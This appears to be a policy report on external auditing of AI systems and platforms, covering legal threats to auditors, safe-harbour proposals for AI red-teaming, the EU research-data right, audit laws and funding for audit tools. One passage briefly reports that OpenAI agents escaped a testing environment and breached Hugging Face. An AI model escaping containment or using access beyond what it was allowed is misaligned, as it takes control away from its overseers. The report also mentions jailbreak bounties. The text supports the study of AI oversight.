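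Auditors also face Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Security researchers had to seek an exemption from it. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have claims dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking. A graduate student without the newspaper's lawyers might drop a project when faced with such an allegation.

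### How Facebook stopped an audit without going to court

A company can stop an audit without proving that anyone broke the law. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, a public website about political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers supplied the data by installing Ad Observer, a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them.

According to the Knight Institute (2021), a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that represented the two researchers, Facebook sent them a cease-and-desist letter two weeks before the 2020 presidential election, demanding that they stop using the extension and take down their earlier results. They refused, and Facebook did nothing more for nine months. In August 2021 it closed their accounts and a lead engineer's, hours after Edelson had told the company that she and McCoy were studying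 disinformation on Facebook about the Capitol riot of January 6.

The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove why Facebook acted, and Facebook's stated reason was privacy. Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform* reports the company's claim that the extension evaded its detection systems and scraped usernames and links to people's profiles. This objection deserves an answer because volunteers can consent only to sharing their own records. Mozilla, which had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it to Firefox users, said that Ad Observer did not collect personal posts or information about a volunteer's friends.

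Facebook also said that it had acted in line with its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Two days after Facebook closed the accounts, the FTC's Samuel Levine wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (Levine, 2021), he called the suggestion that the order required the shutdown inaccurate and noted that Facebook had since admitted this. He added that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that he hoped Facebook was not using privacy as a pretext. Senators also wrote to ask Facebook what evidence it had that the research exposed people who had not consented (U.S. Senate, 2021).

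The FTC's letter refuted Facebook's legal justification for the ban but could not restore the accounts. Levine wrote that resolving disputes between Facebook and outsiders was not the agency's role. Facebook could also justify the ban under its own terms, without relying on the order. The Knight Institute had asked Facebook in 2018 to add an exception to those terms for public-interest research, and more than 200 researchers supported the request in 2019.

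### X's lawsuit over scraping

X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, after it published a report in February 2023. The report claimed that ten reinstated accounts known for hateful posts and conspiracy theories would earn the platform up to $19 million a year from adverts. It also said that CCDH had collected the accounts' tweets with a free scraping program. When CCDH opened an account in 2019, it accepted terms that banned scraping.

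X sued that July. It claimed breach of contract over the scraping, and it brought other claims, including one under the CFAA, over data that CCDH had obtained with another organisation's login to a commercial analysis service. X sought at least tens of millions of dollars for advertising it lost after companies read CCDH's work.

The federal district court in San Francisco dismissed the whole case on March 25, 2024. In the order, reproduced in FindLaw's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc*, the judge rejected X's account of its motives and wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". California's anti-SLAPP law lets courts throw out weak lawsuits over speech on public issues at an early stage. The judge treated collecting data for a report as newsgathering, which the law protects in the same way as publishing the report.

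The statute only let CCDH challenge the suit early, so X could still have pursued a sound contract claim. X's claim failed because of the damages it sought. X had lost money when advertisers read the reports, not when CCDH copied the tweets, and its lawyers conceded that they had alleged no loss that would have occurred if CCDH had scraped the data and thrown it away. Contract law generally covers losses that both sides could have foreseen when they made the agreement. X had not shown that CCDH should have expected in 2019 that scraping would cost the platform tens of millions of dollars.

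The CFAA claim failed too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says this was because X did not show a significant loss.

The order is good for auditors, but narrow. CCDH had also argued that using a scraping ban against public-interest research would violate public policy. The judge did not rule on that argument, so the order does not establish that such bans are unenforceable. A platform that could show a direct loss, such as the cost of servers overloaded by a scraper, would have a stronger case. In late 2024 X also tried to settle the question of damages in advance by changing its terms to charge $15,000 per million posts to anyone who views more than a million in a day. A large audit could reach that limit, though a study of ten accounts probably would not.

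X appealed, and the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* lists the case as awaiting a decision after the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on September 30, 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges appeared sceptical, with one questioning X's theory of damages and another doubting that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions don't always predict their votes, however, and the court could rule for CCDH on damages without deciding whether a platform may forbid scraping for research.

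hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles to sell analyses to employers. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this was probably not hacking, but later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms. A non-profit auditor would have better arguments than hiQ did, but could still spend years in court. More than three years after X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, there is no final judgment in the case.

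| Case | What the court decided | What remains open | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) | Breaking a consumer website's terms is not, by itself, a CFAA crime | Whether free speech protects such audits; civil liability | Closed; not binding on courts elsewhere |
| *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) | Using permitted access for a forbidden purpose is not a CFAA crime | Whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits | Binding nationwide |
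| *X Corp. v. CCDH* (2024) | X cannot recover advertising it lost because of critical reports through these claims | Whether a ban on scraping is enforceable against researchers | Awaiting a Ninth Circuit decision |

### A safe harbour for testing AI

Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to promise in advance not to punish honest auditors. Several of them had run into trouble themselves or knew people who had. They report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, had shown that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce scenes from films. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Replacing suspended accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses.

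Midjourney's terms warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and it cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". An auditor testing whether the model copies films has to generate images that may infringe copyright, so the clause is alarming even if it is mainly aimed at other people.

Fear of a ban also affects what researchers study. According to Longpre and colleagues, some pick milder tests, and some share their findings only with friends. Others turn to models with downloadable weights, which they can run on their own computers without an account that a company could close. These observations come from informal discussions among people who did carry out safety research, so they don't measure how many others gave up. But they suggest that the most heavily used products may get less scrutiny than open models that are easier to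 test.

The proposal has two parts. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, give up any claim under section 1201 and waive the terms that forbid the tests. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal if it suspended one, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly punished.

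In return, auditors would have to report flaws promptly, avoid disrupting the service and stop testing if they came across other people's data. They would usually keep the details of a flaw confidential for about 90 days, which would give the company time to fix it without letting it suppress the finding.

Companies worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer would judge afterwards. Someone who used a model to commit fraud would have broken the rules and would get no protection.

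That works well for lawsuits, which take place after the event, but is less convincing for account bans. If someone is extracting dangerous biological information from a model, the company has to decide whether to cut them off before anyone can tell whether they are an honest auditor. An appeal weeks later does not undo a wrong decision to keep serving them. The danger also grows as models become more capable.

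Longpre and colleagues propose a partial solution in which universities and non-profits vet researchers beforehand. Each institution would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. As long as the company accepted critical institutions as partners, it would not control who audited it. But an artist who noticed that a model copied films might have trouble finding a sponsor. It would make sense to require vetting only for the most dangerous tests and rely on appeals for the rest, since a test of whether a model copies film stills needs fewer precautions than a test about pathogens.

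A company can't promise auditors immunity from prosecution. Generating some kinds of images is illegal in some countries whatever the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance or pass protections of their own. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours from both policymakers and developers, but only for auditors who follow established good practice. They want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm.

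### What the companies offer

When Longpre and colleagues published their proposal in March 2024, existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as one that let someone into another user's account. A researcher who showed that a chatbot gave racist advice would not usually qualify. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, which makes the promise much less useful to an auditor whose findings embarrass the company. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, though the limits remained unclear.

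*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and many of the same co-authors, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, AI company disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A shared system would help because a way round one chatbot's safety rules may also work on others, and whoever finds it currently has to work out whom to tell at each company.

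Companies have been more willing to pay for help finding particular flaws. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could defeat GPT-5's safeguards on a set of biological questions. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which is a reasonable way to handle information about biological weapons but made them contracted evaluators. OpenAI chose the question and controlled what they could publish, so the programme was no substitute for a safe harbour.

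### The European right to data

The European Union has gone further by giving some researchers a legal right to platforms' data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) provides two routes to this data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| | Public data | Non-public data |
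|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation, such as a university |
| Who decides | The platform, under the Commission's supervision | The regulator of the country where the platform is established |
| What they can get | Material already visible on the platform, in real time where possible | Internal records needed for the approved project |
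| Conditions for both | Independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, adequate data security, and a need for the data | The same, plus a promise to publish the results free of charge |

On the second route, a researcher first writes an application explaining which data the project needs and why. The project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health, children or fundamental rights, or the platform's measures against those risks. The researcher can submit the application to the regulator in their own country, which initially assesses it, but the regulator in the country where the platform is established decides. For many of the largest platforms, this is the Irish regulator.

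If the regulator approves, it vets the researcher for that project and sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that providing them would create a serious security problem or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request. The regulator then has another 15 days to decide. A platform can't object because the findings might embarrass it, although the protection for trade secrets gives it some room to argue.

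The second route could not work properly until the Commission settled the details in a delegated act, a set of rules that supplements the main law. It adopted the act in July 2025, and the rules took effect on October 29. They set up a common portal for applications and require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, since researchers can't request a dataset they don't know exists. The act's examples of data researchers may request include the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of platforms' own experiments.

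Auditors could use records like these to answer questions that they can't answer with test accounts. In a European election, for example, data on what TikTok recommended to real users, and how it ranked the alternatives, could help separate the effect of a video's politics from the effect of its style. The audit of the American election could not separate the two. But the auditor would have to trust the platform to hand over complete records, so a sample of test accounts or donated data would still be a useful check.

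Under these conditions, the Mozilla Foundation could argue that it qualifies for public data as a non-profit. But Google could point out that Firefox competes with Chrome, and question whether an audit of YouTube was independent of commercial interests. A newsroom would also struggle to qualify for the second route unless it worked with a university.

The Commission has started to enforce the right to public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had imposed burdensome procedures on researchers. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including obstructing access to public data. The Commission objected to X's terms, which barred eligible researchers from scraping. X had sued CCDH in California for breaking such a ban.

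These cases concern the easier route. Researchers have had little time to audit systems using non-public data, because applicants under the new rules first had to go through vetting, and then possibly an objection, before they could begin their analysis.

Article 40 also does little for most audits of AI products, because products such as résumé screeners and courts' risk scores are not very large online platforms. Among chatbots, ChatGPT is the strongest candidate for designation. Its search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, according to OpenAI, which is well above the threshold. At the end of 2025, however, the Commission was still considering whether to designate it, and the duties begin only some months after designation. A designation limited to search might also leave out much of what people use ChatGPT for.

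### Laws that require companies to hire an auditor

American lawmakers have mostly taken another approach, requiring companies to arrange their own audits. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

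The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Each group's "impact ratio" is its selection rate divided by the highest group's, as in the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without violating that law, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 of them, fewer than 5%. The other 373 may still have complied with the law. Some may not use such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if it carries enough weight in the decision. An employer can decide that it has nothing to audit because its managers have the final say. Outsiders can't tell whether that employer is breaking the law without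 seeing how its managers use the scores.

The city has not done much checking either. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The first fine is at most $500, so an employer with an embarrassing result may prefer to risk a fine rather than publish it.

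Illinois's audit law covers more powerful companies. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI models. The audits start in 2028. Because there are only a handful of such developers, Illinois should find it much easier than New York City does to see which companies have failed to produce an audit. It is too early to say how thorough the audits will be.

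| | Local Law 144 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools in New York City | Large developers of advanced AI models |
| How often | Within a year before use | Every year, from 2028 |
| What an external auditor gains | A published summary, if the employer thinks the law applies | No right of access to the models |

Both laws call the auditor "independent", which is a narrower concept than "external". New York's rules exclude anyone who helped to develop or use the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the employer can still choose the auditor and pay for the audit. An audit that a developer must arrange under SB 315 will also normally need an agreement on access and confidentiality. In this report's terms, these auditors are contracted evaluators. A mandate can strengthen their position because the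 company can't refuse an audit, but the company can usually hire a different auditor next time.

Mandatory reporting does not fill the gap. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger a report under California's SB 53. That law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly as those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. These agents had escaped from a testing environment. An outsider relying on mandatory reports would not have learned of the incident.

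An external auditor who wants to check a developer's audit under SB 315 will have to use the public product, under terms the developer writes. Legislators could improve on this without exposing developers' trade secrets by adding a legal safe harbour to the audit requirement. Developers would then have to tolerate good-faith tests by independent outsiders, in addition to the annual inspection by a firm they hire.

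## Mozilla's fellows, grants and research on audit tools

External auditors would still need funding even if a legal safe harbour protected them. If the companies they examine hire them, they become contracted evaluators, and the people whom AI systems harm can rarely afford to hire them. Much of the money therefore has to come from universities, newsrooms and foundations. Besides paying for individual audits, the Mozilla Foundation paid people to work on auditing as a subject, funded the software that auditors use and studied what auditors lacked.

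The plan came from *Creating Trustworthy AI* (2020), a Mozilla white paper by Becca Ricks and Mark Surman. They wanted people to have more control over the AI in everyday products, and they wanted companies to answer for the harm it does. They expected four changes to bring this about: engineers would adopt better norms, developers would build trustworthy products and components, consumers would demand them, and governments would write and enforce better rules.

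Auditing helps with most of this. Consumers can't choose a fairer product unless somebody has measured fairness, and regulators can't enforce a rule without evidence that a company broke it. Consumer demand is the weakest part of the theory, though, because the people with the most at stake, such as defendants being scored or tenants being screened, are often not the customers who choose the product. For them, an audit is useful mainly as evidence for a court, a regulator or a newspaper.

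### The fellows

Mozilla's fellowships pay people to work on their own projects. Two early fellows were Guillaume Chaslot and Renée DiResta. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Chaslot, an engineer who had helped build YouTube's recommendation algorithm, studied its effects on society, and DiResta studied misinformation.

In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation announced its first group of senior fellows in trustworthy AI, six people whose fellowships could last up to two years. Their subjects varied widely. Apryl Williams, for example, studied how dating platforms treat users of different races, and Lori Regattieri studied AI and the climate crisis. The six joined several existing senior fellows, including Deb Raji.

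In autumn 2020 Raji became a fellow of the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, where she studied how people design audits and what gets in their way. She began working with Mozilla a year later. When she launched her project there, she described most audits as ad hoc, with auditors working in isolation and either writing their own software or making do with mainstream tools that didn't suit them.

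Brandi Geurkink was a senior manager of advocacy at Mozilla, where she created YouTube Regrets, the campaign behind the RegretsReporter extension. She then became a senior fellow in policy and planned to explore data donation as a form of activism and as evidence for policymakers.

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, planned to audit the standard datasets that developers use to train AI models and look for ways to clean them up. Unlike most of the audits described so far, her work examines what goes into a model, which outsiders seldom get to see.

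### An audit of training data

Image models learn from enormous collections of pictures and captions that programs gather from the web. Nobody can read billions of captions, so auditors have to analyze them with software. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes such collections for anyone to examine.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared two LAION datasets, one with about 400 million image-caption pairs and one with about 2 billion. They used a language model that detects hate speech to measure the rate of hateful, targeted or aggressive captions in each. The rate was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset.

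The larger dataset had five times as many captions and a 12% higher rate of hateful ones, so it would contain about 5 × 1.12 = 5.6 times as many hateful captions. If both datasets were random samples of the same web pages, the rate should be the same in both. Birhane and her co-authors also found that a filter based only on the images left some of this text in place, since a harmless photograph can have a hateful caption.

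The 12% is a relative increase in a rate, so it doesn't mean that 12% of the captions were hateful. The detector also makes mistakes, such as flagging a caption that quotes abuse to condemn it. If it makes them equally often in both datasets, the comparison is still sound, but the rates themselves are less reliable.

A dataset audit shows only what a model could have learned. In a follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane and others tested 14 models trained on datasets of these two sizes. The effect of the bigger dataset depended on the size of the model, which an auditor could not have predicted from the captions alone. Among the larger models, the bigger dataset raised the probability of labelling a photograph of a black man as a criminal by 65%, and of a Latino man by 69%. Among the smaller models, it lowered those probabilities by 20% and 47%.

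### The Open Source Audit Tooling project

Raji's project, Open Source Audit Tooling, began in February 2022. Mozilla gave it two guiding questions: what tools and resources do auditors need, and how can people be encouraged to build them? It focused on open-source tools partly because shared software had helped other communities develop common standards and vocabulary.

Mozilla planned three phases over the coming year.

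| Phase | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survey existing audit tools, classify them and find the gaps | Done, in the study by Ojewale and colleagues |
| 2 | Consider remedies, such as a public challenge or a Mozilla hub for audit tools and datasets | Partly done: the study makes recommendations, including a central repository |
| 3 | Launch challenges or products, and hold workshops with tool developers | No challenge or product on the project's page; Mozilla did fund eight tools in 2023 |

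The first phase took longer than the year Mozilla had allowed for all three phases. Ojewale and colleagues, a team of five that included Raji and Birhane, were still adding tools in September 2023 and published their preprint in 2024. The same five people wrote the survey of academic audits in which Birhane and colleagues defined an audit.

### Counting 390 tools

The team began in August 2022 with 148 tools found in audit studies, news articles, government reports and similar sources. They then searched the web for kinds of tools they had few examples of, and followed references from one tool to the next. This added 181 tools by October 2022 and another 61 over the following year. They sorted the 390 tools into seven stages of an audit.

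| Stage | Tools | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 43 | The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm |
| Setting standards | 184 | Microsoft's checklist for fairness in AI |
| Getting data through the company | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Collecting data independently | 42 | Selenium, which automates web browsers |
| Measuring performance | 116 | IBM's AI Fairness 360 |
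| Communicating results | 2 | Google's Facets, which displays datasets visually |
| Pressing for change | 13 | The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

The counts come from the text of the preprint and add up to 412, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. The preprint's summary table has slightly higher figures, such as 194 for standards and 126 for performance, but the percentages for access and data-collection tools fit the lower ones. The tally has since grown to more than 400 tools in *Technical AI Governance in Practice* (2025), a workshop abstract that evidently draws on the same research.

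Even the figure of 390 overstates how many tools an auditor can use. Raji's definition of a tool covered any resource that supports an audit, and 75 of the tools are statements of principle or similar documents. Only 8% of the tools for setting standards include any code or data, so the rest won't help an auditor who needs to collect 10,000 TikTok recommendations.

The study's main finding is that most tools serve the middle stages of an audit, from setting standards to measuring performance. These stages have about six times as many tools as discovering harms, communicating results and pressing for change combined. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that tool developers have concentrated on evaluating systems and neglected the work that holds companies to account.

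That is probably right about the effort, but the number of tools is a poor measure of need. Only two tools help to communicate an audit, yet ProPublica told the public about COMPAS without special software. Newspapers, websites and ordinary charting programs do this reasonably well, and none of them counts as an audit tool. The team found no registry of audit reports where an auditor could learn what others had found about the same product, which is a more convincing gap.

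The study also found that for-profit companies built 9 of the 12 tools (75%) for getting data through a company, but only 8 of the 42 (19%) for collecting it independently. Those two counts are similar, so the difference comes from everyone else, who built 34 tools for independent collection but only 3 for getting data through a company. This makes sense because outsiders can't provide access to data they don't hold. They depend on companies for official access and largely on one another for tools to collect data independently.

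Tools for independent data collection are also more often open source (about 74%) than access tools (25%). Tools for measuring performance fall in between, with 30% proprietary. Proprietary tools are awkward for an audit because readers who can't inspect them have to trust the scores they produce.

### What auditors asked for

Ojewale and colleagues also held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, ranging from technology companies to newsrooms. One of the practitioners' most frequent complaints was about data. An auditor from a campaign group wanted a way to force companies to hand it over, because those given access were usually "the people who are willing to say nice things".

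A journalist proposed an "inspectability API", a standard interface that platforms would have to provide for researchers. They could use it to vary a user's profile, location and other details and see what the platform would show that user. The researchers who audited TikTok before the 2024 election used 21 phones with false locations. With an inspectability API, they could instead have requested the feed of a viewer in Texas who watches Republican channels, then changed only the channels.

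An inspectability API would save auditors a great deal of effort, but the platform would know which requests came from them and could manipulate the answers. The journalist seems to have been well aware of this, saying in the same interview that platforms required to provide API access had always somehow made accountability work impossible, and that an exemption from American anti-hacking law would help more. The API would therefore be most useful alongside donated data, which could show whether its answers matched what users saw.

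Someone at a start-up preferred an independent public archive of platform data, open to anyone with an idea for using it. Unlike an API, an archive would let researchers work without alerting the platforms, which often make them explain what they want to study before granting access. But the archive's keepers would have to protect a great deal of personal information, and removing names from such records isn't enough to make them anonymous.

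Auditors also struggled with data they already had. A government auditor said that 90% of the work was understanding tables and columns and deciding which ones to combine. A journalist described building custom scrapers that broke "all the time". The survey found no tools for managing or cleaning audit data. Solving this problem doesn't require any company's permission, which makes it attractive to a funder.

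Even with 184 tools for setting standards, it was still unclear what audits should measure. Some auditors found the tools too vague, and others thought they dealt with little besides fairness. As legislators wrote audits into law, an auditor from a campaign group asked, "What are we auditing for?" An employee of a large technology company wanted regulators' guidance to distinguish between a legal minimum, a technically feasible way of meeting it, and best practice for companies that wanted to do more. The COMPAS dispute suggests why another general statement of principles would not help, since ProPublica and Northpointe could both have promised to be fair while disagreeing about how to measure fairness.

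Several auditors doubted the methods that popular tools use. Among tools for measuring performance, the most popular on GitHub, a website for sharing code, was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's decision. For example, it might attribute most of a loan rejection to the applicant's income. Ojewale and colleagues cite critics who argue that such estimates are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for deciding whether a procedure was just. Official guidance still often recommends explanation tools like SHAP.

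### Why auditors build their own

The study recommends common infrastructure in place of improvised toolkits and reports that every interviewee wanted shared resources. But the interviews also contain good reasons for auditors to keep building their own tools. One auditor said that existing software would only complicate the work. Another, an internal auditor, said that the team's verdicts had influence within the organisation because the team had built the testing system and nobody could get a second opinion elsewhere. Shared tools would weaken that kind of authority, but they might help anyone who wants to check the results.

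In an earlier survey of 152 practitioners by Raji, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Joy Buolamwini, 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit. It isn't obvious that auditors should share a procedure when their targets differ as much as a résumé screener and a TikTok feed.

More than 65% of those 152 practitioners said they lacked "accountability", which the survey defined as a commitment from the audited organisation to fix the problems within a set time. Better software can't supply that commitment. Some of the people Ojewale and colleagues interviewed had seen companies block publication of an audit or restrict what it covered. One thought audit designers should give as much attention to an audit's penalties as to its methods.

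Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their evidence. They recruited participants through their own professional networks. Of the 27 interviews, 22 were with people in North America and 5 with people in Europe, and eight or nine of the 35 participants were government staff who shared a single interview. They searched for tools in English. Translated searches on engines such as Baidu found nothing new, which they sensibly blamed on their method rather than on a lack of such tools. Their list ends in September 2023, so it leaves out Petri and other recent tools in which one model tests another.

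The study also has a mild conflict of interest. It recommends that foundations provide more long-term funding, but a prominent American foundation supported the research, and two of the five authors gave Mozilla as an affiliation. The interviewees did ask for such funding, though, as would be expected.

### Eight small grants

Mozilla began funding tools before the survey came out. In March 2023 the Mozilla Foundation (2023) announced that its Technology Fund would give eight open-source projects up to $50,000 each. The table roughly matches these projects to the survey's stages.

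| Project | What the team planned | Main stage |
|---|---|---|
| CrossOver | Simulated users that record what platforms recommend | Collecting data |
| AI Forensics | Easier tools for investigating TikTok and YouTube | Collecting data |
| Countering Tenant Screening | Gathering screening reports and the experiences of rejected renters | Collecting data |
| Gigbox | Pooling data from people who work through apps such as Uber | Collecting data |
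| Evaluation Harness | New datasets for testing language models in several languages | Measuring performance |
| Zeno | Software for exploring how a model behaves | Measuring performance |
| Reward Reports | Documents comparing a system's behaviour with its designers' expectations | Setting standards |
| AI Risk Checklists | Open checklists based on the AI Incident Database | Setting standards |

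Half of the projects collected data independently, compared with only about a tenth of the tools in the survey. Mozilla was therefore supporting the kind of tool that companies have least reason to build. No project in the cohort focused mainly on communicating results, although Ojewale and colleagues classify Gigbox as an advocacy tool because it helps workers to organise.

One small grant went to the Finnish company Check First for CrossOver, which placed monitoring devices in volunteers' homes so that its simulated users connected from ordinary residential addresses. The devices recorded what sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Google News recommended, and the team compared this with data from the platforms' APIs where those existed. A mismatch would show that researchers who relied on the API were studying something other than what people saw. Check First had already run a pilot in Belgium,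 and used the grant to plan 14 more devices in seven countries with French-speaking populations, including Mali, Senegal and Canada.

Mozilla funded AI Forensics to improve its existing tools. The team had studied recommendation systems for more than seven years and had already released most of its tools, but few others could use them because the code was difficult to work with, poorly documented and not well tested. The team also hoped to bring in researchers from poorer countries, whom studies of algorithmic bias often leave out.

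Access was harder for the tenant-screening project because there is no public product to query or feed to scrape. A landlord buys a report on an applicant from a screening company, and the applicant may see only the rejection. Without renters' help, an external auditor might have no data. Wonyoung So, who led the project, planned to collect the reports from renters and use them to infer patterns in the companies' algorithms.

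The whole cohort could receive at most $400,000, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most basic of their four levels of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for a single AI company. The grants were large enough to build or improve a tool but not to maintain it for long, although Mozilla hoped to make the projects "sustainable in the long run". AI Forensics, at least, has lasted as an organisation and was still publishing investigations of large platforms in 2025.

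### The cuts of 2024

In November 2024 TechCrunch reported that the Mozilla Foundation was laying off 30% of its staff and closing two divisions, advocacy and global programmes. Mozilla replied that advocacy was still a critical tool and that the foundation was changing how it did this work, not giving it up. An overview that Mozilla updated in 2025 still lists advocacy among the foundation's methods, along with education, funding and innovation.

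The reply may well be sincere, but the closure affected the core of Mozilla's work on auditing. Geurkink was working in advocacy when she created YouTube Regrets, and the head of global programmes had introduced the senior fellows of 2022. An organisation without a campaigns division can still campaign, but it is less likely to rebuild a browser extension, recruit more than 20,000 volunteers and then spend months pressing YouTube about the results. The survey from Raji's project had also just identified advocacy as one of the stages with the fewest tools.

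Mozilla's language has also changed. Mozilla Foundation's *This is who we are* uses "Trustworthy AI" as a heading for the 2020s in its timeline, but the mission on the same page is to deliver "people-first alternatives" to existing technology. The theory in the 2020 white paper included both building better products and checking other people's, and this mission shifts the emphasis towards building. A small foundation can't do everything, but building an alternative to YouTube doesn't reveal what YouTube recommends to the people who still use it.

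Mozilla Foundation kept the fellowships going, and its *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* offered up to ten places for year-long projects. It listed auditing AI systems as one of six subjects, alongside privacy, climate justice, protecting creators, community control of data and open infrastructure. Independent fellows would get a stipend of $100,000 and fellows based at a host organisation $75,000, and every fellow would get another $25,000 for their project.

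Seven host organisations described the work they wanted a fellow to do, and none asked for an audit of an AI system, which suggests that auditing was not a high priority. The closest request came from Baraza Media Lab in Kenya, which wanted help with the risks of AI in African journalism, including bias. Others wanted a study of surveillance in the Middle East, data on police violence in Brazil, or tools for quantum computing. An auditor would have had a better chance applying as an independent fellow.

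Mozilla promised to announce the appointments in June 2026, but in late July Mozilla Foundation's *Supporting tech's next leaders* still listed only the 2025 fellows. It isn't clear whether any of the new fellows is an auditor. In one respect, the 2025 group clearly improves on the field that Ojewale and colleagues surveyed, since nine of its eleven members were based outside Europe and the United States, in places such as Namibia, Tunisia and Brazil.

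The foundation's other programmes have moved further from auditing. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, Mozilla's Democracy x AI Cohort for 2026 offered $50,000 each to about ten projects that use AI to promote transparency, strengthen accountability or protect democracy. Audit tools could get the same sum in 2023, but the 2026 projects use AI to watch institutions and need not examine AI itself. *Detroit to Host First Gathering of Artists Reimagining the Future of Technology* (Mozilla Foundation, 2026) describes a gathering of artists that Mozilla and the Doris Duke Foundation held in Detroit in November 2026.

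### Paying journalists

The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism, runs an AI Accountability Fellowship that pays reporters to investigate AI and trains them in methods that include auditing algorithms. The fifth group, nine journalists from five continents, started at the end of September 2026, according to Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026). Over ten months they will look into data centres and other physical infrastructure, the models governments use to make decisions, and surveillance.

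| Programme | Recipients | Money for each | Most it could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Technology Fund, 2023 | 8 audit tools | Up to $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Mozilla fellowship, 2026 | Up to 10 people, in six subjects | $100,000 or $125,000 | $1.25 million |
| Mozilla's Democracy x AI Cohort, 2026 | About 10 tools that use AI | $50,000 | About $500,000 |
| Pulitzer Center fellowship, 2026–27 | 9 journalists | Up to $25,000 | $225,000 |

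A Pulitzer fellow gets at most a quarter of what Mozilla offers its less senior fellows. Newspaper staff reporters may need only their expenses covered, but at least four of the nine Pulitzer fellows are freelancers, and $25,000 is not much for ten months of slow, technical and legally risky work.

In return, the Pulitzer Center gets journalists who find people who have been harmed, publish for a wide audience and can embarrass officials into replying. Mozilla's grants for tools couldn't buy this work, which falls at the start and end of an audit, where Ojewale and colleagues found the fewest tools. From this year, each fellow must also write an "impact plan" that sets out who could use the findings and how those people will hear about them. Fellows must also write up their methods so that other reporters don't have to start from nothing.

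The Pulitzer Center credits past fellows with work that led to new legislation in Brazil and uncovered evidence that people used in lawsuits. This is the Center's account of its own programme, and Brazil might have passed the legislation anyway. Still, more than 65% of practitioners said they lacked these kinds of results. The approach has the opposite weakness to Mozilla's, because a reporter can expose one government's risk score without producing any software that others can use. Another reporter investigating a different score may have to file similar requests and clean similar data by hand.

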